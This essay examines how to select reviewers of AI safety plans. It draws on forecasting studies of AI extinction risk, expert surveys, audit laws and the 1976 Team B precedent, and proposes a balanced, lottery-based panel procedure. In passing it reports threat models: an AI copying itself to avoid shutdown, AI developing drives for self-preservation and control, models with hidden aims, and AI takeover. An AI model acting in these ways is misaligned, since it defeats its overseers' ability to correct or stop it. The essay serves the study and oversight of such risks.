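These two experts' estimates differ by a factor of 250, yet they think the evidence for a catastrophe is equally strong and disagree about the evidence against it. Lohn made up the divisions to fit the medians of two real groups, and nobody knows whether those groups reasoned this way. A selector could learn how candidates reason by following Lohn's advice to ask each one how strong the evidence is on each side. An expert who admits to a great deal of ignorance might change their mind after reading a good safety plan, while one who admits to very little probably would not.

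A stated probability is also the easiest measure to fake. A candidate who wants a seat reserved for moderates can say 5 percent, and probably nothing will happen before the review ends to prove the answer insincere.

### Do the two sides converge when they talk?

Reviewers' starting positions matter more if discussion doesn't lead them to agree. The Forecasting Research Institute tested twice whether discussion brings people closer together, and participants hardly converged at all.

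The first test was the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants were either experts on particular risks or "superforecasters", generalists with a record of accurate short-range predictions. They forecast dozens of events, explained their reasoning and could earn money for persuading others, but few changed their minds. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, the median expert put the chance of human extinction by 2100, from any cause, at 6 percent, and the median superforecaster put it at 1 percent. The two groups differed most on AI, where the median forecast for extinction was 3 percent among experts and 0.38 percent among superforecasters.

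Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, suspected that participants looked for evidence to confirm their existing views, especially about distant events, where a wrong forecast would never embarrass them. The people most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run, and they overestimated how worried everyone else was. This pattern fits the explanation, though someone can misjudge other people's opinions and still be right about AI. The format may also be partly to blame, since several participants complained afterwards about arguing through slow written comments with mostly anonymous teammates.

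The second test was an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why and what evidence would change their minds. It ran for eight weeks in spring 2023, and Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues published the results in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024). The institute recruited 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 experts concerned about AI. The concerned experts were recruited through staff at the project's funder, Open Philanthropy, and the wider effective altruism community. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

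| Median forecast | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100 (at the start) | 0.10% | 25% |
| AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100 (at the end) | 0.12% | 20% |
| By 2100, AI outperforms people at thinking tasks in over 95% of economically relevant fields | 90% | 88% |
| AI causes severe harm to humanity within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |
| Year in which AI replaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |

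An existential catastrophe meant extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. The concerned group moved by five points, but the discussion didn't cause all of that. Three of the six members who lowered their estimates said they did so because politicians and the public had started paying more attention to AI risk after GPT-4's release. Each side could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't explain the gap.

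Adversarial collaborations often don't change participants' beliefs. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, a survey of scholars who had taken part in them, about 34 percent reported that beliefs had shifted, 24 percent said they had not, and 41 percent gave a more complicated answer.

Rosenberg and colleagues also looked for "cruxes", questions whose answers would change people's minds. One of the best cruxes that would be settled by 2030 was whether METR or a similar group would find that an AI model could copy itself and avoid shutdown. Learning the answer was expected to close only about 1.2 points of a 22.7-point gap. The economic effects of AI and most measures of its abilities were even weaker cruxes.

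The groups disagreed mostly about the longer run. They differed over how soon AI would far surpass people, how often AI systems would develop dangerous goals, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond. These differences reflected more general habits of thought. Sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, and they distrusted long chains of theoretical argument. Concerned participants started from the observation that many species died out after a more intelligent one arrived.

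A sceptic in this sense could still be a demanding reviewer. One member of the sceptical group wrote that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk", and another thought the same policy was right whether the chance of a vast disaster was 1 percent or 25 percent.

### Scored forecasts

A forecast can be scored once the outcome is known, which gives forecasters a reason to be honest. A common penalty is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Forecasters minimize their expected penalty by stating the probability they believe. Someone who believes 50 percent but states 10 percent raises their expected penalty by 0.16.

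For rare events, though, this incentive almost disappears. Someone who believes the probability is 1 percent but states 0.1 percent adds only 0.00008 to their expected score, far too little to detect over any realistic number of questions. Disagreements about AI catastrophe are often between probabilities of about this size.

By 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute could score 38 of the tournament's 172 questions. Its post *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that both experts and superforecasters had underestimated AI. The largest surprise was that AI reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. Experts had given that outcome a probability of 8.6 percent, and superforecasters 2.3 percent. Across four AI benchmarks, experts had given the actual results an average probability of 24.6 percent, and superforecasters 9.7 percent.

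This is not strong evidence that the more worried group had been right all along, because the two groups were about equally accurate over all 38 questions. Individual forecasters in both groups were less accurate than a simple rule that assumed nothing would change. Forecasters' accuracy also didn't correlate significantly with how dangerous they thought AI was in the long run. Someone could badly underestimate AI's progress in mathematics and still be right that people will keep it under control.

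For now, a selector can't use forecasting records to decide which camp deserves more seats. Scores measure skill rather than leaning, and skilled forecasters can belong to either camp. Scores may still help a selector choose among candidates from the same camp. The median of everyone's forecasts was clearly more accurate than a typical individual's. The next large batch of tournament questions will be settled in 2030, too late for the reviews now under way.

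Requiring reviewers to take part in forecasting would also affect who applies. Commenters on the tournament's announcement noted that 51 percent of the experts dropped out, compared with 19 percent of the superforecasters. Many good reviewers might not have the time or patience for forecasting.

### Narrower questions

Questions about particular events reveal more than a single question about doom, but whoever selects the reviewers can tilt the result by choosing which events to ask about. The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a three-year project, regularly surveys AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* covers a round held in May and June 2026, which asked how likely it was that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause 100 billion dollars in damage by 2050. The median expert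 gave this a 62 percent chance, and the median superforecaster 70 percent. In a 2022 project, superforecasters had been less worried than experts about extinction. The two projects surveyed different experts, but a selector who asked only about smaller disasters could easily class a superforecaster as an alarmist.

A reviewer's estimate of AI risk also depends on how fast they expect AI to progress. LEAP asked experts for the chance that, by 2100, an AI-related catastrophe would kill more than a tenth of the world's population within a five-year period. The median estimate was 2 percent if AI was still only a capable assistant in 2030, and 10 percent if it matched or surpassed the best humans by then. Two reviewers with different overall estimates may therefore agree about how dangerous a given kind of AI would be and disagree only about when it will arrive.

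Even specialists can get the wording wrong. After publishing *Introducing LEAP*, the Forecasting Research Institute had to revise the post and its report because it had misdescribed answers to a question that asked panellists to predict one another's views. Candidates can also guess which answers will win them a seat, especially if the selector uses the same questions every time.

### Public record and affiliations

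It is harder for people to fake what they wrote before anyone offered them a seat. For example, anyone who glanced at Nitze's and Graham's articles before Team B met would have seen how they leaned. But this method favours people who publish little, and ambitious candidates may learn to keep quiet. A selector or a critic can also quote the most extreme sentence someone wrote years ago.

Affiliations are easier to look up but less informative. Christiano heads the Alignment Research Center, which studies how to make AI systems do what people intend. He previously led alignment work at OpenAI and was head of AI safety at the US government's AI Safety Institute, and he recently joined OpenAI's board (Patel, 2026, *Paul Christiano*). A selector sorting people by employer could count him as industry, government or nonprofit, but couldn't tell from any of those labels that he is among the most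 worried people in the field.

Links to effective altruism are a better, though imprecise, guide. About 42 percent of the tournament's experts had attended one of the movement's meetups, compared with 9 percent of the superforecasters. The experts were the more worried group, but most of them had never attended one. Social ties probably influence opinions about AI. In the adversarial collaboration, one of the most informative cruxes for each side was whether its own peers would change their minds.

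### One line or several clusters?

All these measures are harder to use because opinion doesn't run along a single line from relaxed to alarmed. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, concluded that AI experts fall into two clusters. He emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had written machine-learning papers, and the 111 who responded rated nine statements on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

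Those who thought future AI would be a tool without goals of its own also tended to think people could always turn it off and that others overstated the catastrophic risks. Field calls this the "controllable tool" view. The opposite view, "uncontrollable agent", is that AI systems will develop drives for self-preservation and control, and that researchers should worry about catastrophe. Asking everyone to read a short article on AI hardly changed their answers.

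Field found strong correlations between the answers, but he did not test whether people form two groups. The same correlations would appear if opinions varied along a single scale, with most people near the middle. The average response to the statement that people overstate catastrophic risks was 3.13, close to neutral, with a standard deviation of 1.19. The standard deviation would have been about 2 if the experts had been split between the two extremes. This doesn't rule out two groups with milder views, but it gives a selector little reason to assume that every candidate belongs to one of them.

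Some opinions did not depend much on which side of the divide a respondent was on. Respondents' views on whether an AI could have a welfare that people ought to care about had little to do with their other views. Seventy-seven percent of respondents agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, including many who thought that others exaggerated those risks.

Field also found that the least worried respondents knew the least about AI safety research, and suggested that some scepticism comes from unfamiliarity. But the link was weak, as knowing the term "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would all seek things like self-preservation, accounted for only about 5 percent of the variation in whether people thought the risks were overstated. The causation could also run the other way, since people who already worry about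 AI have more reason to read about it. The sceptics in the adversarial collaboration remained sceptical after spending a median of 80 hours on the subject.

About one in ten people responded, so the sample may also be unrepresentative. Safety researchers were much more worried than academics or people in industry, but the sample included at most ten of them.

### Why one scale is not enough

A reviewer's general views about AI are only part of how they judge a safety plan. Suppose two reviewers are assessing a developer's safeguards for its next model (the numbers are invented).

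| | Chance that the model is dangerous | Chance that the safeguards fail if it is | Resulting risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer who expects dangerous AI soon | 90% | 1% | 0.9% |
| Reviewer who expects slow progress | 10% | 50% | 5% |

On the usual scale, the first reviewer counts as an alarmist and the second as a booster. Yet the first would probably approve the plan, while the second thinks it is careless and puts the risk more than five times higher. A selector who recruited only people like these two could report a balanced panel without knowing which would judge more harshly.

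An expert who is worried about AI can have a very specific objection. Christiano, for example, has recently argued that AI companies should stop improving their training algorithms for now, largely because thieves could steal the results. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, reports that Christiano thinks fixing the security might take six to twelve months. Someone with his general outlook might judge a plan that solved this problem much more favorably than one that ignored it.

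A selector therefore needs to measure at least two things, how soon and how likely a candidate thinks dangerous AI is, and how much the candidate trusts the kind of safeguard under review. It is best to measure that trust before the candidate sees the plan, because afterward nobody can separate the candidate's leaning from an honest reaction to the plan.

### The moving centre

Any measurement also goes out of date. In November 2026 Christiano opened a lecture series in Toronto by saying he saw "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years". *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) quotes his definition of a takeover, in which AI systems pursuing their own goals are in charge and people can no longer stop them. A week later Christiano put the risk for the coming year closer to 10 percent than 1 percent. He was speaking for himself, not for OpenAI.

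Christiano's estimates were already high, so he has not gone from moderate to alarmist. But the roles held by people with such views have changed. He is now a member of the safety committee of OpenAI's board, one of the bodies that can settle disputes between the company and its assessors. He also acknowledged that few people share his view that companies should stop improving their algorithms.

Worry also seems to have spread among staff. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, reports from more than two dozen sources that many employees at the two companies no longer think their strongest internal models can be released safely. Some believe the problem can be fixed, and others want training to stop. This was not a survey, and worried employees have more reason to talk to a journalist than contented ones. Still, a reviewer who doubted that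 the models could be released safely would now share that view with many of the people building them.

The best figures on how far opinion has moved come from LEAP, in which the same people answered the same question in mid-2025 and again in April and May 2026. They rated AI's likely effect on society by 2040 on a ten-point scale, where 8 is comparable to electricity and 9 to agriculture. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, so the gap between them halved. About three quarters of the participants moved by no more than one point, while 15 percent moved up by more than that and 11 percent moved down by more than that.

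That scale measures how important AI will be, not how dangerous, so the sceptics can accept a higher score without giving up their main position. In the same survey, the median superforecaster expected AI to be able to outperform most professionals at desk work by 2047, three years earlier than the median expert did. Yet 70 percent of superforecasters and 58 percent of experts thought AI would be good for the United States over the next 20 years. The median expert in the May and June survey put the chance of AI killing a tenth of humanity by 2030 at 1 percent, even if progress is rapid.

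The more optimistic panellists argued that smaller disasters would probably come first and push governments to act. Their case now depends on people responding in time rather than on AI staying weak, and nothing that has happened so far refutes it.

Both surveys came before the autumn's long run of mathematical results from AI, so they may understate how worried experts are now. Christiano gave those results as one reason for his present view. But a shift in opinion does not prove that the new opinion is right, as the missile gap scare showed.

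Fixed quotas become a problem when candidates' estimates shift. Suppose a rule reserves a third of the seats for people who put the risk below 1 percent, a third for those between 1 and 10 percent, and a third for those above 10 percent. A pool of nine candidates with estimates of 0.1, 0.4, 0.8, 2, 4, 8, 15, 20 and 30 percent fits the rule. If events then lead all nine to triple their estimates, the lowest band will have one candidate, the middle three and the highest five. A third of the seats are still reserved for the lowest band, so the selector must recruit from outside the pool or tempt someone to understate their estimate.

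Whether that is good depends on why opinion moved. If the candidates were caught up in a panic, the quota protects the people most likely to notice it, but if they were responding to strong evidence, the quota protects a view that the evidence has weakened.

The selector could instead divide the current pool of candidates into thirds. Those seats would always be easy to fill, but the panel would shift with opinion in the field, and in this example somebody at 2.4 percent would now count as a sceptic. With either kind of quota, the selector has to remeasure the candidates for each new panel and publish the measurement date with the results.

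## How could reviewers be chosen so that neither alarmists nor boosters dominate?

No procedure can guarantee a fair panel, but a fixed one can make the panel much harder to stack. An independent public body would publish a neutral question, record the views of qualified candidates, let the developer and its critics each reject a few names, and draw equal numbers from each camp by lot. People with strong commitments would argue for and against the plan but have no vote. Most of these steps have a track record in other fields, but nobody has tried them together on an AI safety plan, so the case for the whole procedure is an inference.

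### Fix the question before naming anyone

The appointing body should publish the panel's mandate before it looks for reviewers. Otherwise it can word the question to suit people it already has in mind. Under a mandate like Team B's, reviewers would answer the question, "Is there a good case that this plan is inadequate?" A developer might prefer, "Is there any proof that this plan will fail?" Honest reviewers could answer yes to the first and no to the second on the same evidence. Under a neutral mandate, reviewers would estimate how likely each danger is if the developer follows the plan, and say what evidence would most change their estimates.

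Reviewers can agree that a risk is 1 percent and still disagree about whether that is acceptable. The officials who will use the report should therefore state in the mandate what level of risk is acceptable. After the Team B exercise, the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence similarly wrote that policymakers "must define the questions, not the answers".

*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a detailed proposal for outside review of the leading developers, recommends pre-registration, the scientific practice of stating questions, measures and criteria for success before seeing any results. It also recommends letting auditors widen their inquiry, because a company can meet the wording of a narrow commitment without fulfilling its purpose. That freedom has risks. Team B used it to spend much of its effort on old estimates. One solution is to let the panel add questions as long as it publishes its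 reasons and still answers the original ones.

Specialists should answer the technical questions in a separate report. They can test, for example, how often a safeguard blocks requests for help with a biological weapon. Judgements about whether a model has hidden aims, or how its successors will behave, depend much more on what the reviewer already believes. In their overview for the Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026), Gueorguieva, Bogen and O'Shaughnessy say there is little agreement about the main risks or how they might arise. The mixed panel would start from the specialists' results and concentrate on these harder judgements.

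The FRONTIER Act, a bill before Congress, divides review in a related way. Daniel King, a researcher at the Foundation for American Innovation who supports the bill, explains that a large developer would need an auditor to certify that it follows its own safety framework. Only a developer with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in development spending over three years would need a licensed verifier to judge whether the framework is good enough.

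Reviewers' leanings matter most when they judge whether a framework is good enough, but checking compliance with it can also take judgement. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) gives the example of OpenAI's first framework, in which OpenAI described its risk thresholds as "speculative".

### Find an appointer without a stake

American lawmakers have started to require outside audits, but they mostly let the developer choose the auditor.

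| Law or bill | Who decides which reviewers qualify | Who chooses among them | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act | The law sets rules on expertise and conflicts of interest | Developer | Enacted, takes effect in 2028 |
| FRONTIER Act | Commerce Department licenses verifiers | Developer | Before House committees |
| Connecticut pilot | State consumer-protection department approves up to five verifiers | Usually the developer | Enacted |

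The Illinois law's audit rule applies to developers that build the most advanced models and have annual revenue above $500 million. According to the law firm Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026), the auditor checks whether the developer has complied with the law, and the developer must publish a redacted version of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it.

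California has focused on who may audit. In September 2026, the governor signed two laws that create a framework for verification organisations and a register of auditors (StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors*, 2026). The register must be ready by January 2029, when unregistered people will no longer be allowed to carry out the audits the laws cover (Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws*, 2026). Virginia has asked a legislative commission to recommend a licensing system, and lawmakers there may consider a bill in early 2027 (Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*).

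Licensing can keep out incompetent auditors, but it doesn't stop a developer from choosing the most lenient competent one. AI Frontiers' *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* makes this objection to licensing schemes in general. King replies that verifiers will compete on their reputations and can lose their licences for biased or shoddy work. Reputation does help, but a developer may also avoid a verifier known to be strict. Cooley and King also mention no requirement in either the Illinois law or the FRONTIER Act for a range of opinion among reviewers.

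A public body has less to gain from a lenient review, but it can also stack a panel, as Kennedy's vaccine committee showed. The appointing body should therefore list the qualified candidates and choose among them by lottery. Under a modest change to the FRONTIER Act, the Commerce Department would still license verifiers but would assign them to developers by lot. To get a mixed panel, the department would also need to draw individuals from several organisations, because people in the same organisation may share an outlook.

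Reviewers' pay matters as well, because an auditor may hope for more work from the same client. *Frontier AI Auditing* wants research on other ways to pay and progress towards them by the end of 2026, but it does not recommend one. The main options are:

- Developers could pay into a common fund, as Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes. This would break the link between one reviewer and one client, but somebody neutral would have to run the fund.
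- The law could require developers to carry liability insurance, which AI Frontiers prefers. An insurer that underestimates a risk loses its own money. However, it can't lose more than it has, so this incentive is weakest for the largest catastrophes.
- The industry could fund a standards body under government supervision. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, describe a proposal of this kind by Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, modelled on the body that oversees American stockbrokers. It would be a suitable appointer only if the companies that fund it had no say in choosing reviewers.

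### Screen for conflicts, then record opinions

The appointing body would next invite applications and check candidates' competence and financial ties. *Frontier AI Auditing* would bar lead auditors from owning shares in the company under review and make everyone else disclose theirs. It would let people who recently left a leading developer do narrow technical work under supervision. Bak-Coleman argues that the AI Evaluator Forum's standard is too lenient about family and friends and lets evaluators' donors hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies. A good questionnaire would cover both.

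Screening can change the balance of opinion by accident, as the Environmental Protection Agency's ban on its own grant-holders may have done. The appointing body could check for this by comparing the mix of views among candidates before and after screening. If a ban on shareholders removed half of one camp and almost none of the other, the body would need to look for more candidates before going further.

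Before seeing the plan, all candidates would estimate how likely dangerous AI is by certain dates and say how much they trust the kind of safeguard the developer uses. The first answer would place them in a camp, and the second would help the two sides decide whom to reject. Those who became reviewers would answer again at the end, so readers could see how much the review had changed each reviewer's views.

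### A worked draw

Suppose 30 people pass the screening, of whom 20 lean towards thinking AI is very dangerous and ten lean the other way. There are 14,307,150 ways to choose nine people from the 30. The number of ways that give the larger camp seven seats is 77,520 (the ways to choose seven people from 20) times 45 (the ways to choose two from ten).

| Seats for the larger camp | Ways to choose the panel | Probability |
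|---|---|---|
| 7 | 77,520 × 45 = 3,488,400 | 24.4% |
| 8 | 125,970 × 10 = 1,259,700 | 8.8% |
| 9 | 167,960 × 1 = 167,960 | 1.2% |
| 7 or more | 4,916,060 | 34.4% |

An unrigged lottery would therefore give the larger camp at least seven of the nine seats about a third of the time, whether that camp was the more worried or the less worried one.

The developer and its critics could then each strike two names from each camp. If they choose different people, 16 candidates remain in the larger camp and six in the smaller one. The appointing body draws four from each camp and adds a chair whom both sides accept. To find the chair, it could name five people without strong commitments, let one side shortlist three, and let the other pick one of them.

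The draw balances opinions about AI in general, while the strikes remove the reviewers with the most predictable opinions about this plan. Suppose the ten people in the smaller camp range from 1, the most lenient, to 10, the harshest. The critics strike 1 and 2, and the developer strikes 9 and 10. The camp's average stays at 5.5, but the average of the four people drawn depends much less on luck, because the strikes reduce its standard deviation from about 1.2 points to about 0.5.

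No camp can now hold more than four of the eight seats other than the chair's, and no official or company can pick a reviewer it favours. But the chair could decide every vote in which the camps split four to four. Requiring six votes for a verdict prevents this, because one camp and the chair have only five. The mandate must then include a rule for when neither side gets six. A deadlock blocks release if the developer needs the panel's approval, but allows it if the developer may release the model unless the panel objects. No choice of members can make that rule neutral, so officials should set it openly.

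The procedure has other costs:

- The smaller camp has a third of the candidates but half of the seats, not counting the chair's. After the strikes, each of its members has a 67 percent chance of a seat, compared with 25 percent in the larger camp.
- The strikes can remove eight of the 30 people, perhaps including some of the best. They take 40 percent of the smaller camp but only 20 percent of the larger one.
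- Each camp needs at least eight qualified people, or four strikes could leave too few to fill its seats.

### Argument, dissent and scoring

The people with the strongest commitments can still contribute as advocates. The developer would defend its plan, a team of critics with the same access would attack it, and each side would answer the other in writing. The teams should have similar seniority, unlike those at the CIA in November 1976. Neither team would vote or draft the verdict, so readers would know which documents were arguments and which were findings.

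The developer also needs a chance to correct factual errors. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes letting companies comment on draft findings at set points, recording their comments, and sending unresolved disputes to arbitration.

All reviewers would then sign their own estimates and reasons, including any dissent. *Frontier AI Auditing* cites evidence that financial audits improved when lead auditors had to sign their findings. The AI Evaluator Forum wants companies to let evaluators report where they disagree with the company's employees or with one another. Signing may make some reviewers more timid, particularly if they hope to work for the developer later, so it would be sensible to also bar them from taking a job there for a year or two afterward.

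Finally, the reviewers would forecast events whose outcomes will be known within a year or two, such as whether outside testers will defeat a particular safeguard. The appointing body would score the forecasts for accuracy, publish the scores, and use them when it next chose among candidates. The scores would provide little evidence about the chance of a catastrophe, but they could help identify reviewers who are consistently overconfident about safeguards.

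| Step | Where people have tried it | Basis for using it on AI safety plans |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral mandate, published first | Pre-registration in science | *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes pre-registration |
| Separate technical questions | The two technical B Teams | The FRONTIER Act makes a related division |
| Independent appointer | Random assignment of appeal judges | Inference, though several proposals would change who pays |
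| Screening | National Academies | Illinois law, *Frontier AI Auditing* |
| Recorded opinions | Forecasting research | Inference |
| Strikes by both sides | Arbitration | Inference |
| Draw within camps | Lotteries for judges, though not by opinion | Inference |
| Advocates without votes | Courts | Inference |
| Signed estimates and dissents | Courts, intelligence estimates | *Frontier AI Auditing* and the AI Evaluator Forum propose parts of it |
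| Later scoring | Forecasting tournaments | Inference |

### Team B under the same rules

Under a neutral mandate, the 1976 panel would have considered whether Soviet aims were more threatening than the official estimate suggested, less so, or about the same. Recording members' opinions would have shown that the diplomats, generals and professors on the panel shared an outlook. To draw members from each camp, the CIA would then have had to find people who thought the estimate too gloomy, such as the State Department's analysts.

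PFIAB could have proposed the challenge or heard the result, but not both. Nitze and Graham could have taken part as advocates, and readers would have known to expect a one-sided case from them.

Objections from the other camp would probably have kept the passage about the missing submarine-detection system out of the report. Signed estimates would have recorded the disagreements that Team B's agreed text left out. Scoring would have shown that the forecast of 500 Backfire bombers was wrong, but only in 1984, too late to help the officials who read the report in 1976.

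Other errors would have remained. Both American figures for the accuracy of Soviet missiles were wrong in the same direction, so a panel that mixed believers in each would not have found the right one. It became clear only in the 1990s how afraid the Soviet leaders themselves were. The Senate committee thought that press leaks had reduced the value of the exercise, and a procedure that gave secret data to more people would have made leaks more likely. No law would have required Bush to use the procedure.

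Team B was right that the Soviets wanted superiority, but a mixed panel that needed six votes might have stated this less firmly. Members who were sure of it could still have said so in their signed estimates.

### Would it work in practice?

The shortage of qualified people is a serious problem. *Frontier AI Auditing* estimates that only a few hundred people work full-time on outside safety evaluation of the most advanced AI, and many experts in the field own shares in the companies. If each of the six companies in the White House accord were reviewed every six months, the twelve panels a year would have 108 seats, 48 of them for the smaller camp. Even if everyone served twice a year, that camp would have to supply 24 people, and more to allow for strikes. Separate systems in each state would make the shortage worse. The Business Software Alliance, an industry group, opposed California's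 laws partly because they could further fragment regulation.

Some reviewers can come from outside AI evaluation. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* compares six kinds of organisation that could check whether a developer keeps its commitments. It rates AI evaluation firms high on AI expertise and low on experience of compliance reviews, and gives the largest accounting firms the opposite ratings. None of the six scores high on all five criteria. Statisticians, security specialists and engineers from other dangerous industries could fill some of the seats if they had a good technical report to work from.

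Recruiting from other fields would also reduce the overlap among reviewers. For example, METR and Transluce both now assess OpenAI, and Bak-Coleman notes that a METR board member was once a founding adviser to Transluce.

Equal seats give candidates from the larger camp a reason to disguise their views, and some will. In the worked example, a member of the larger camp who survives the strikes has a 25 percent chance of a seat. Passing as a member of the smaller camp would raise that to 57 percent, because seven candidates would remain for that camp's four seats. One successful impostor would give the larger camp five seats, and with the chair's support it would have six votes. Checking candidates' earlier writings and inviting public objections would catch some impostors, but not all.

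Giving the camps equal seats would also mislead readers about expert opinion if they took the panel for a sample of the field. The panel's report should show how all 30 candidates split alongside the reviewers' estimates. The minimum of eight people per camp would exclude a view that almost no qualified person holds, though its supporters could still submit evidence. Where the evidence is strong, the appointing body could draw six members from the larger camp and three from the smaller one. It would then have to raise the threshold to seven votes so that the larger camp couldn't decide everything alone.

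A mixed panel risks producing a bland compromise when it must agree on one text, but here the reviewers sign separate estimates. Deadlock is more likely, given how little the two sides changed their views in the Forecasting Research Institute's project on AI risk. A safety panel might end with four estimates near 1 percent and four near 20 percent. Officials would find that less convenient than a single figure, but they would know that the verdict depended on a disagreement the evidence couldn't settle.

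Moynihan's defence of Team B is harder to answer. He thought competitive analysis should "sharpen the issues" and make comfortable committees face the weak points in their arguments. That takes people who believe the official view is wrong, and a panel of moderates might be too polite to do it. The procedure gives the job to the advocates, who can be as committed as they like but do not write the verdict. They would therefore have less influence than Team B had, and some of the best critics might refuse to take part.

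### One mixed panel or two opposed teams?

Senator Wallop's idea of separate competing teams suggests a simpler design. One team would openly argue that the safety plan is inadequate, another that it is sound, and a separate judge would decide. Nobody would need to measure the members' leanings or worry that members were hiding them, because both teams would be partisan by design. The teams could also start quickly, whereas a mixed panel might take months to assemble.

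Two opposed teams need a neutral judge, who is hard to find, and the 1976 exercise never had one. Someone must still choose a fair person or small group to judge, and their leaning matters far more than that of one member of a panel of nine. A judge also needs enough technical knowledge to recognise a bad argument from a confident expert. And two teams leave no obvious place for a third view, such as that the plan deals well with one danger but misses another.

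Two opposed teams would suit a regulator that already has the legal power to decide, its own technical staff and little time. The European Commission may come to fit this description, as it can evaluate models on its own authority. American developers have no comparable judge yet, so for them it makes more sense to have two opposed teams present the arguments and a mixed panel decide. This would cost more, because it requires two teams of advocates as well as the nine reviewers. *Frontier AI Auditing* estimates, with very high uncertainty, that a moderately thorough audit lasting several months would cost a million dollars or more.

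The Senate committee wanted competing estimates, but from groups without "narrow preconceptions, of whatever kind". For a safety plan, the appointing body could draw two mixed panels from the same list and give them the same mandate and evidence. If the panels disagreed, officials would learn how much the verdict depended on who was drawn. Two panels would need at least 16 reviewers and two chairs, which is too many for every review. An occasional double review would still test whether the procedure works.
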